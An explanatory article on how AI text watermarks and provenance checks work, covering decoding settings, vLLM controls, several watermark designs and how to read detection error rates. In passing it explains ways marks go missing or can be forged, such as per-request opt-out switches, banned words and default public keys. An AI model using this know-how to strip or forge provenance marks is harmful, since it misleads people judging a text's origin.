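# Can the origin of AI text be shown when deployers control the decoding loop?

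## How a language model's text is produced and how its origin can be shown

Text provenance is evidence of whether a language model produced a passage and, if so, which one. It became pressing for AI companies in August 2026, when a European Union rule took effect requiring AI providers serving the EU market to mark AI-generated content. Google was already using a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of the same technique for future Claude models. An October update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) extends the company's provenance work on images and audio to text in the EU.

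Software adds this kind of watermark in one small step, when it picks the next word. Whoever runs the model can usually change that step, and often has good reasons to do so that may have nothing to do with hiding where the text came from.

### From scores to a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. Logits can be any number, including negative ones, so the software turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeated step is called the decoding loop,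 and the choices that shape it are called the decoding settings.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) distinguishes two operations in the decoding loop that most accounts treat as one. The software first reshapes the probabilities, then draws a token from them.

Anthropic uses the opening "The weather today was cold and" as an example. This illustration assumes that only five words can follow it, and the numbers are invented. The logits are 3.31 for "overcast", 2.61 for "grey", 2.10 for "windy", 1.47 for "damp" and 0.09 for "sugary". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15%, 8% and 2%. The table shows the same five words under various settings. Its last column is entropy, which measures how much choice remains.

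| Setting | overcast | grey | windy | damp | sugary | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 25% | 15% | 8% | 2% | 1.81 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73.1% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.16 |
| Temperature 2 | 35.0% | 24.8% | 19.2% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 2.15 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 55.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 0 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 51.0% | 25.5% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 0 | 1.71 |
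| "overcast" banned | 0 | 50% | 30% | 16% | 4% | 1.63 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoding loop divides every logit by a temperature, T, before the softmax, so the probability of a token v with logit z(v) becomes exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the relative gaps between token probabilities, and one above 1 narrows them. Temperature never removes a token, so at 0.5 "sugary" still has one chance in a thousand.

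Truncation removes the less probable tokens from the choice. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach p, so the set is larger when the probability is spread over many tokens and smaller when a few tokens hold most of it. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. With a setting of 0.1 and a top token at 50%, min-p removes anything under 5%, which here means only "sugary". Truncation is useful because small probabilities add up over many steps. In an example from Aboulalaâ, implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at every step, so a passage of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds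 on the mistake.

To ban a token, the software sets its score, or logit, to minus infinity. The token's probability falls to zero, and the probabilities of the other tokens rise in proportion. Banning "overcast" doubles the probability of every other word in the table. A ban is one example of a logits processor, code that changes the scores before a token is drawn. Other logits processors add a fixed bonus to chosen tokens or penalise tokens that have already appeared.

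The order of these operations affects the result. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, applies bans, bonuses and penalties first, then temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p, and then draws a token. Nguyen and colleagues show what can happen when temperature comes before truncation. After a sentence about rainbows that ended "dispersion of", the model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 cut that to 34.4%. Applying top-p next raised it only to 38.2%, because the temperature had made many unlikely tokens probable enough to stay in the top set. Applying min-p instead raised it to 80.9%.

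Nobody has found decoding settings that suit every use. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, says that temperature is chosen by ad hoc experiment for each application. An earlier survey, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), reports a comparison of several methods on open-ended writing in which none was clearly best. So it is normal for two companies to run the same model with different decoding methods or settings.

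The last step is to draw the next word at random from those that remain. The remaining words are laid end to end along a line of length 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, and a random number between 0 and 1 determines which word is chosen. If the number is 0.62 and the settings have changed nothing, it falls in the stretch from 0.50 to 0.75, so the next word is "grey". Because the random number carries no information about language, a watermark can replace it with a number computed from a secret key without the reader noticing.

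Some generation methods depart from this pattern. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one, which is what vLLM does when the temperature is set to zero. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Backtracking returns to an earlier token after an unwanted phrase appears and draws again from there.

### Entropy, or how much choice there is

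The entropy of a token is H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign flipped. When the next token is certain, its probability is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. For two equally likely tokens, the entropy is −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1), or 1 bit. For ten, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Raising 2 to the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is 1, 2 and 10 in these cases. The five weather words have an entropy of 1.81 bits, which is equivalent to about 3.5 equally likely words.

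When a language model writes real text, it often has little choice of next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B produced while reasoning through competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale usual in this work, so roughly four in five tokens had a lower entropy than a coin toss. The model had choice mostly at connecting words such as "however" and "suppose", and hardly any at word endings or pieces of formulas. *EARL* (2025) reports a similar pattern in code for designing hardware, where over 80% of tokens had an entropy below 0.15.

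The tuning that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant further narrows the choice of next token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared Llama models before and after this tuning and found that it cut the effective number of next tokens by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, the number could fall from 12 to 1.2.

A watermark embedded in the random draw of each word needs more than one possible outcome. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work and has reached "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so a watermark can't influence it. Decoding settings can also limit the possible outcomes. Top-k with k = 2 halves the entropy in the table, and greedy decoding removes it. A company that lowers the temperature to get sober, consistent customer-service replies also reduces the entropy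 a watermark needs, probably without knowing it.

### Three kinds of evidence

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the available methods into watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and detection. These can be grouped into three kinds of evidence according to who has to cooperate.

Marks placed in advance put evidence of a text's origin in the text itself. A sampling watermark makes the random choice of each word depend on a secret key, and a checker with the key later counts how often the words agree with it. A weight watermark is a pattern in the model's parameters, meant to mark ordinary output whichever software chooses the words. Anyone who knows about cruder marks, such as hidden Unicode characters, can delete them.

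A post hoc detector can judge unmarked text without any preparation. It looks at how predictable the wording is, or at features it has learned from examples of human and machine writing. These features include stylistic tells, which are words and constructions that models use far more than people do. Anthropic mentions a fondness for the word "quietly". Because the detector analyses the text that the decoding loop produced, changing the loop's settings can affect detection too. Dathathri and colleagues point out that such detectors do badly on kinds of text they were not trained on, and that the differences they rely on may shrink as models improve.

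Records of a text's origin can be kept outside the text, for example in a searchable log of everything a provider's models have generated or in a signed note in a file's metadata. A log works under any decoding settings because it stores the output itself. But it requires someone to store every conversation, and Dathathri and colleagues consider the loss of privacy a serious drawback. A metadata note doesn't require storing conversations, but the note is lost when a reader copies the text out of the file.

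With all three, a positive result is far more informative than a negative one. OpenAI warns users of its checking tool that content with a "not_detected" result may still have come from OpenAI, for instance because someone stripped the metadata or the watermark degraded. Anthropic's key can show that Claude was involved, but it cannot show whether any other model was. It also cannot distinguish a passage that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited.

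### How researchers report errors

Nearly every method gives a text a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the text counts as machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that score above the threshold, and the detection rate (called the true positive rate in many papers) is the share of machine texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate is nearly meaningless without the false positive rate. Dathathri and colleagues therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, which has become common practice.

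Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human-written text, a large share of the text it flags can be human-written. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays with such a detector, and it catches 90% of machine-written text. If 100 of the essays are machine-written, it flags 90 essays correctly and 9 wrongly. If only 10 are machine-written, it flags 9 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged essays are human-written.

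A p-value is the probability that a text without the watermark would score at least as high by chance. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), an illustrated guide, has a paragraph with eight places where another word would have served as well. About four of the eight would match the key by chance in unmarked text, but seven match in the marked version. If each place is an independent coin toss, seven or more match by chance 9 times in 256, a p-value of 3.5%, which is weak grounds for accusing anyone. Short texts are hard to judge because they have few such places. A text ten times as long with the same proportion of matches, 70 out of 80, has a p-value of less than two in a trillion.

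People often make two mistakes with p-values. The first is to read 3.5% as the probability that a person wrote the text. That probability also depends on how much of the text under examination is machine-written, as the teacher's two piles of essays show. The second is to ignore how many tests were run. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays at a threshold of 1% should expect to flag about a hundred of them. The same problem arose in a dispute about min-p. Nguyen and colleagues reported that human raters preferred its output, and *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-tested their data in twelve comparisons. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% level, but only one did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

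The holder of a watermark's key can calculate in advance roughly how unmarked text will score. The makers of a post hoc detector instead have to measure its false positive rate on samples of human writing, and the result holds only for similar writing. Dathathri and colleagues note that the rate may be higher for non-native speakers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail at a low false positive rate. If a tenth of human texts score above all machine texts and the rest score below them, the AUROC is 0.9, but the detector catches no machine text at a false positive rate of 1%. For anyone who has to act on individual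 cases, the detection rate at a low false positive rate is the more useful measure.

### Provider, deployer and user

The provider is the party that develops a model or an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer runs or uses a model in its own product or work (the EU's AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition). The user types the request and receives the text. One firm can have more than one of these roles. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* records that the company signed the EU's code of practice as a provider of both models and systems. Anthropic is also a deployer because it runs the Claude chatbot.

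How much a deployer controls depends on where the model runs. If a company uses a model through a provider's interface, the decoding loop runs on the provider's machines, and the company can adjust only the settings that the provider exposes, such as temperature. A company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain, runs the loop itself and can change any part of it. In vLLM, each request has a setting for whether to apply a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their own watermarking method needs the cooperation of those who run the models, and that it is difficult to enforce on open models run by many different parties.

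We should therefore ask whether each kind of evidence depends on the deployer's cooperation, and how much of it remains when a deployer refuses to cooperate or has simply chosen different settings.

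## Finding out who controls the decoding loop

Anyone who has to mark AI text or judge where a text came from first needs to know who ran the model and what they could change. The same model can produce marked text through one route and unmarked text through another. Most AI text comes through one of four routes: the provider's own chat product, the provider's API (which lets a customer's software send requests to the model), a partner company's cloud, or the deployer's own machines.

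| Route | Who runs the decoding loop | What the deployer can alter | Who decides whether to watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's chat product | The provider | The wording of the request | The provider |
| Provider's API | The provider | The request and any settings the provider exposes | The provider, unless it gives customers a choice |
| Provider's model on a partner's cloud | The partner or the provider, depending on their agreement | The request and any settings the cloud service exposes | The provider and the partner |
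| Open-weight model on the deployer's machines | The deployer | Everything, including the code of the loop and the model's parameters | The deployer |

In a chat product, users can't change the decoding settings, but their requests affect how many words the model chooses, and so how much of a watermark the text can carry. Anthropic says a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, while a proofread essay may contain too few corrections for the watermark to be detected. Code usually carries less of the watermark than prose, though comments leave some room for it.

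An API provider can accept different settings for different models, so a deployer has to check the current documentation for the exact model in use.

Partner clouds are harder to judge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their own interfaces, which may expose different settings from the model provider's. A provider may also announce a watermark without specifying whether it applies on partner clouds. When Anthropic announced that it would apply its watermark globally, it discussed regions but not partner clouds. A deployer who needs marked text from a partner cloud should get written confirmation that the service adds the mark. Without that confirmation, a missing mark is very weak evidence about whether a text came from the service.

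Who controls the software matters more than who owns the machine. A company that rents a server from Amazon and loads an open-weight model onto it has the same control as a company with its own machines. AWS's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling* covers such a setup, with vLLM running on Amazon's AI chips. Other firms run open-weight models themselves and sell access through an API. Their customers can change only what the firm exposes, even though anyone could download the same model and change everything.

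### What an operator can change in open software

vLLM gives its operators a great deal of control without any programming. Its settings largely follow those of OpenAI's text completion API, with additions such as beam search. Each request can include these settings, among others:

| Setting | Effect | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | Adds a number to the scores of chosen tokens | Encouraging or discouraging particular words |
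| Allowed tokens | Removes every token that is not on a list | Restricting an answer to "yes" or "no" |
| Banned words | Blocks the token that would complete a listed word | Keeping out slurs |
| Penalties | Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared | Reducing repetition |
| Structured output | Removes tokens that would break a required format | Producing valid data for another program |
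| Beam search | Extends several partial texts and keeps the most probable | Looking for the most probable wording overall |
| Watermarking | Applies the engine's watermark unless the request turns it off | Marking text |

vLLM limits a logit bias to between −100 and 100. Small values shift the odds gently. In the weather example, adding 1 to the score of "damp" raises its probability from 8% to 19%. Adding 100 would multiply its odds by more than 10⁴³, which in practice forces the model to choose it, and subtracting 100 amounts to a ban.

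Banning a word is more complicated than banning a token, because a word can consist of several tokens. vLLM blocks only the last token, and only when the earlier ones have just appeared. If a model builds "quietly" from "quiet" and "ly", it can still write "quiet" but cannot follow it with "ly". vLLM also looks up each banned word with and without a space in front, since these are often different tokens. A publisher might ban words a model overuses just because readers find them tiresome, which would also remove some of the clues that post hoc detectors use.

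The presence penalty applies once a token has appeared in the response, the frequency penalty grows with every appearance, and the repetition penalty also counts tokens in the prompt. Some settings cannot be combined. For example, vLLM rejects logit biases and min-p under speculative decoding, which saves time by typically having a smaller model draft several tokens for the main model to check.

*Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes vLLM's built-in watermark, which works at the random draw and preserves the model's probabilities. The operator who starts the engine decides whether it has a watermark, but each request has a switch that lets the software or person sending it turn the watermark off for that request. According to *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), vLLM marks every request of a watermarked deployment unless the request opts out. Beam search requests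 have the same switch.

A developer who writes the requests can therefore turn off a mark that the operator believes is on every output. An operator who has promised marked text needs a way to prevent this, or at least a record of each request's settings.

Even when watermarking is switched on, some of the text may not carry the mark. Guo and colleagues explain that when the last few tokens repeat a sequence from earlier in the same response, vLLM draws the next token with ordinary randomness, and the detector doesn't count that token. vLLM's code also has an internal flag for requests where the engine skips the watermark. The safest check is to run the detector on a sample of the deployment's real output.

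Operators can also add their own watermark. *vllm-sbw* (Ceppi and Sanchez, 2026) is a logits processor that adds a bonus to the scores of a set of tokens chosen with a key. The operator loads it when starting vLLM, and each request can then set the size of the bonus or remove it. The package's public documentation includes a default key, so if an operator keeps that key, anyone can check or forge the watermark.

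Other open programs have comparable hooks. In Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, the operator adds a mark by passing a watermark configuration to the function that generates text. The detector must have the same configuration, according to the library's guide, *generation features*. llama.cpp, a program that can run models on an ordinary laptop, also lets the operator set logit biases and require an output format.

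Custom rules may also become easier to move between programs. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes a shared layer in Dynamo, the company's software for running models at scale. The layer translates one specification of a logits processor into the forms required by vLLM and two other programs for running models, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. For now, the only processor included with the layer is one that forces a fixed sequence of tokens.

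### Ordinary reasons to change the loop

Deployers often need output that another program can read. JSON, a common data format, has strict punctuation rules, and one missing bracket can make the receiving program fail. AWS explains how vLLM prevents such errors on Amazon's chips. Before each token, vLLM works out which tokens the format allows next and stores the result as a bitmask, a list with one yes-or-no entry for every token in the vocabulary. It then applies the bitmask to the logits, so it can sample only allowed tokens.

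Tool calls use the same mechanism. In a tool call, the model requests an action from another program, such as a weather lookup, and must supply the right inputs in the right format. vLLM converts the description of those inputs into a format rule.

Suppose the weather tool needs a city and a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The model has almost no choice about the brackets, field names and punctuation, and the user's question has probably fixed the city, so only the unit is left to choose. A sampling watermark carries its signal in the model's choices between tokens, so it can leave almost no signal here, even though nobody has tried to remove it.

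Safety filters also need access to the loop. A service for children can ban slurs, and a filter can backtrack when the model begins a phrase the operator forbids. vLLM can also end a response early when the model gets stuck repeating a pattern of tokens.

Researchers use hooks to study and train models. One vLLM setting makes the engine emit a text supplied in advance while it calculates the probability the model would have given each token. vLLM's developers intend this for debugging and training research, not for serving customers. But a server with this setting can emit a text without the model having chosen any of the words, so a record of the server's output alone is weaker evidence of the text's origin than it seems.

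Some deployers have a good reason to turn off the watermark. An application may ask a model the same question ten times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence, but a watermark can make the answers agree anyway. Guo and colleagues tested the watermarks in vLLM 0.30 this way, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 600 trivia questions. All ten short answers were identical for 36% of the questions without a watermark and for 99.9% with vLLM's default watermark. The watermark computes its random numbers from a key and the last few words, so answers that start the same way get the same numbers and continue the same way.

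This made the agreement useless for predicting whether an answer was right, as its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.5, which is chance. The accuracy of the most common answer also fell, from 57.1% to 54.7%. Another mode in vLLM solved the problem for short answers but not for JSON answers. With that mode on, all ten JSON answers were identical for 91% of the questions, compared with almost none when the watermark was off.

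Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, describes software that holds several hidden sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, which restores variety when someone repeats a prompt. Where a deployment still uses a single key, the mark may be missing only because the application needed varied answers.

### Which providers mark text by default

Anthropic watermarks text from its new Claude models worldwide. It explained in August 2026 that it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It mentioned no way for customers to opt out, and it planned to add the watermark to older models over the following months. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that much of Claude's text carried the watermark by November 20. The date and model version both matter, because a passage that an older Claude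 model wrote in September may well be unmarked.

OpenAI limits its watermark by product and region. It announced a phased approach on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the watermark, called textGrain, is for eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in the EU, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. The API option was available immediately, and marking in ChatGPT and Codex was due within weeks, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). API customers get unmarked text by default, so a company that must deliver marked text through the API has to turn the watermark on.

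SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok models, chose the opposite default for its API. According to SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking*, the API marks text from Grok models unless a customer's team administrators opt out. The decision therefore rests with administrators, whereas in vLLM any developer who writes a request can make it.

Dathathri and colleagues' account of Google's watermark covers the Gemini chatbot. It does not establish what Google's API customers receive by default in late 2026, so a deployer has to check with Google.

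The route matters especially for Mistral because the company also releases open-weight models. A deployer who downloads one of them decides whether to apply Keyrings, vLLM's built-in watermark or nothing, whatever Mistral does in its own products. For text from Mistral's own services, it helps to know when the company switched the watermark on and for which products.

These defaults strongly affect how informative a negative result is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of an API's text comes from customers who keep the default setting, and that the detector catches 90% of marked text and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. If the watermark is on by default, the detector flags about 86% of the API's text, and a negative result cuts the odds that a passage came from that API by a factor of about seven. If the watermark is off by default, the detector flags only about 5% of it, and a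 negative result lowers those odds by less than 5%.

An editor in December 2026 might suspect that a contributor wrote an article with ChatGPT. The text may carry OpenAI's watermark if the contributor used ChatGPT in Paris, but in Chicago OpenAI adds no watermark by default, so failing to find one there would give the editor no reason to drop the suspicion. A contributor who used an application built on OpenAI's API might not know whether its developer had opted in to watermarking.

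### Who can check for a mark

A mark is useful only to people who can test for it, and in late 2026 few people can. In August, Anthropic promised a detection API for Claude's watermark, but Stellman reported on November 20 that most people still had no way to check for it. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. Stellman notes that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys. They have reason to, since someone with the key to a sampling watermark could forge the mark as well as find it.

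With an open-weight model, the deployer holds the watermark key. A company can check whether a leaked memo came from its own watermarked system, but an outsider can't unless the company shares the key or runs the test. If the company denies that its model wrote a text, the outsider has to trust that it applied the watermark, kept the key and reported the result honestly.

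## Putting a watermark into the sampling step

The keyed numbers behind a sampling watermark come from a pseudorandom function. It always returns the same number for the same key and input, and nobody without the key can tell its output from random numbers. Mistral compares this to generating coin tosses from a secret number. Anyone who knows the number can regenerate the sequence and check whether a record of tosses matches it.

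The input is usually the last few tokens, called the window, so the numbers change from one position to the next. A checker who has the key and the finished text can recompute all the numbers, and the basic tests don't require the prompt or the model.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the green-list watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It needs only a logits processor, and the vllm-sbw add-on works in much the same way. Before each token is chosen, the software uses a hash function to scramble the key and the preceding tokens into a number, then uses that number to split the vocabulary at random. A fraction γ of the tokens goes on the green list and the rest on the red list. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and then samples the next token as usual.

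Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and", the green list includes "grey" and "damp" but not the other three candidates. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of each green word by e², or about 7.4. "Grey" rises from 25% to 59%, and "overcast" falls from 50% to 16%. At the next position the window has changed, so the split is different.

The detector repeats the splits and counts the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test is

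z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. With T = 200, γ = 0.5 and 130 green tokens, chance would produce 100, the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, and z is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A checker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can set the threshold at 117 green tokens, or at 122 for a rate of 0.1%. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so a well-designed detector counts a repeated phrase only once.

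The number of green tokens in a marked text depends on how much choice the model had. When two tokens are equally likely, half of all splits put them on the same list, and the bonus changes nothing. The other half put them on different lists, and a bonus of 2 then makes the green token 88% likely. Averaged over all splits, the chosen token is green 69% of the time. A 200-token text would need about 158 such choices to reach 130 green tokens. When the next token is nearly certain, the bonus rarely changes it, which protects the text from errors but leaves almost no signal in that token.

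The bonus also changes what the model writes. If one word has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, a bonus of 2 raises the likelier word to 98.5% when only that word is green, lowers it to 55% when only the other is green, and leaves it at 90% otherwise. Its average over all keys is 83%, so the watermark makes the model choose the less likely word more often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider the effect on quality negligible. Later designers have mostly looked for distortion-free watermarks, which leave every token's probability unchanged when averaged over keys.

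### Gumbel-max sampling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed a distortion-free watermark while he was a guest researcher at OpenAI. It leaves the scores alone and replaces only the random draw. For every candidate token, the function returns a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token a probability p, the software computes r^(1/p) and picks the token with the largest result. Here are the weather words with invented values of r:

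| Word | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 50% | 0.42 | 0.176 |
| grey | 25% | 0.81 | 0.430 |
| windy | 15% | 0.77 | 0.175 |
| damp | 8% | 0.35 | 0.000002 |
| sugary | 2% | 0.93 | 0.027 |

"Grey" wins. "Sugary" has the highest r, but its low probability means raising that number to the 50th power, which nearly wipes it out.

Over all keys, each word is still chosen with exactly its original probability p. The chance that a word's result falls below x is x^p, so the density of its result at x is p·x^(p−1). For the word to be chosen with result x, every other result must fall below x. The chance of this is x^(1−p), because the other words' probabilities add up to 1 − p. Multiplying the density by this chance gives p·x⁰ = p, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives p.

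In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson explains that users don't notice such steering because nearly every output is already sampled from an enormous number of possible texts that are about equally good. The key can therefore select among them without making the text worse.

The detector looks up r for each token in the text, gives the token a score of −ln(1 − r), and adds up the scores. A token with r = 0.5 scores 0.69, "grey" with 0.81 scores 1.66, and a token with 0.99 scores 4.61. In unmarked text, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score per token is 1. Marked text has a higher average because the sampler is more likely to pick a token when its r is high.

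When n tokens are equally likely, the chosen token's average score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, the nth harmonic number, H_n. The exponents are all the same, so the token with the largest r is chosen, and its score is the largest of n scores. Each score behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at random after an average of one year, so the largest score corresponds to the bulb that lasts longest. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average. The next takes another 1/(n − 1) of a year, and so on until a single bulb remains, which lasts one more year on average. Adding these times gives H_n.

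A token with probability 1 therefore averages 1, the same as unmarked text. A choice between two equally likely tokens averages 1.5, and a choice among ten averages 2.93. The five weather words, with their unequal probabilities, average about 1.99.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test. In unmarked text, the sum of T scores follows a Gamma distribution with a mean of T and a standard deviation of √T, which gives a p-value directly. A marked 100-token text with two equally likely words to choose from at every position would score about 150, which unmarked text of the same length reaches about six times in a million.

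Real text is much less favourable. Suppose only 20 of the 100 tokens were such choices and the other 80 were certain, which is close to the proportion that Wang and colleagues measured in mathematical reasoning. The expected score is then 110, and unmarked text reaches that score 16% of the time. The average marked text would need about 27 tokens in the favourable case and about 570 in the realistic one to reach the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. When the choices are five times rarer, the text must be about twenty times longer, because the tokens that were certain add random variation to the score without adding any signal.

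### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, the Google watermark that Anthropic adapted for Claude, picks each word by a knockout tournament.

The software first draws a set of candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token can appear several times. The key assigns each token a 0 or a 1. The software then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with a 1, choosing at random if they tie. The winners go into the next round, where the key assigns new 0s and 1s, and the last remaining candidate becomes the next token. A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates, so in practice the software calculates how each round would change the probabilities instead of drawing them all.

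If a word's own value is g (0 or 1) and the total probability of all words with a 1 is G, one round changes the word's probability from p to p(1 + g − G). The table applies this formula to the weather words, with a 1 for "grey" and "damp", and compares the result with a green list that favours the same two words.

| Word | Unmarked | Green list, bonus of 2 | One tournament round |
|---|---|---|---|
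| overcast | 50% | 16.1% | 33.5% |
| grey | 25% | 59.4% | 41.8% |
| windy | 15% | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| damp | 8% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| sugary | 2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Both methods favour the same words, but only the tournament is distortion-free. Every word has the same chance of getting a 1, so g and G both average one half over all keys. Their difference therefore averages zero, which leaves p unchanged on average over the keys.

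The detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for the words in the text and averages them over all rounds and positions. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In the first round, a choice between two equally likely words raises the average to 0.625, and a choice among ten raises it to 0.725. If only one word is possible, the average stays at 0.5. Later rounds add less because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice. Using more rounds strengthens the mark, which gives the detector a clearer signal and leaves less of the word choice to chance.

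### Keeping answers varied under one key

A watermark is distortion-free only on average over all possible keys, but a company normally runs its model with one key. Gumbel-max sampling with a fixed key and a fixed window has no randomness left, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. In a trivia test, Guo and colleagues showed that such a loss of variety can do harm.

A related problem arises when a window recurs within a single answer. The function returns the same numbers as before, and the model can get stuck in a loop. The usual remedy, which vLLM uses, is to leave tokens with a repeated window unmarked. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found that in reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window when the model answered general questions, and 34% when it solved programming problems.

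The watermarks that OpenAI, Meta and Mistral published in 2026 all add some randomness to try to restore variety while keeping the mark detectable. OpenAI and Meta add it to each token, while Mistral mainly adds it once per request.

*textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text* describes OpenAI's method. Its lead author, the statistician Xiang Li, gave a simplified example in an interview with the Chinese science reporter 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In the example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, and both words remain possible under any single key. The key reduces the entropy of the choice by 12%, from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, whereas Gumbel-max would remove all of it.

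The operator of textGrain sets in advance the fraction of the entropy that the key may remove, called the entropy budget β. It ranges from 0, which is ordinary sampling, to 1. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the technical report, gives an example in which the candidates to follow "The morning was" are "warm" at 30%, "cold" at 25%, "mild" at 15%, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" at 10% each.

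1. The key sorts the words into blocks. "Warm" and "calm" together have 40%, "cold" and "sunny" have 35%, and "mild" and "bright" have 25%.
2. The software sets up a table with a row for each block and several equally likely columns, and the key gives every cell a random value. The software then spreads the probability over the cells. It favours cells with better values, keeps each block's total unchanged, and limits how much a column can reveal about the block so that the entropy loss stays within the budget.
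3. The key picks a column. In the example, this column gives the blocks probabilities of 4%, 69% and 27%.
4. The software draws a block at random and then a word from it, keeping the original proportions within the block. Here it draws "cold".

In that column, the probability of "cold" has risen from 25% to 49%, and that of "warm" has dropped from 30% to 3%. The distribution over the six words still has 1.96 of its original 2.43 bits of entropy, so another request with the same prompt could well continue differently. The budget applies to the average over keys, so a particular key can remove more or less entropy at a particular word.

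To check a text, the detector rebuilds the blocks, the cell values and the chosen column. It looks up the cell for the block that contains the actual word and converts that cell's value to a number between 0 and 1. It then adds up the same kind of score as for Gumbel-max.

Meta's TextSeal gets its variety from a second key. At each token, the software picks one of two keys at random and applies Gumbel-max with it. If two words are equally likely, the two keys give the same next word half of the time and different words the other half, so an even choice between the keys preserves half of the entropy on average. The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it averages the scores from both. Only one of the two scores carries a signal, so averaging halves the signal. It reduces the random variation by only a factor of √2, so the ratio of signal to noise falls by √2.

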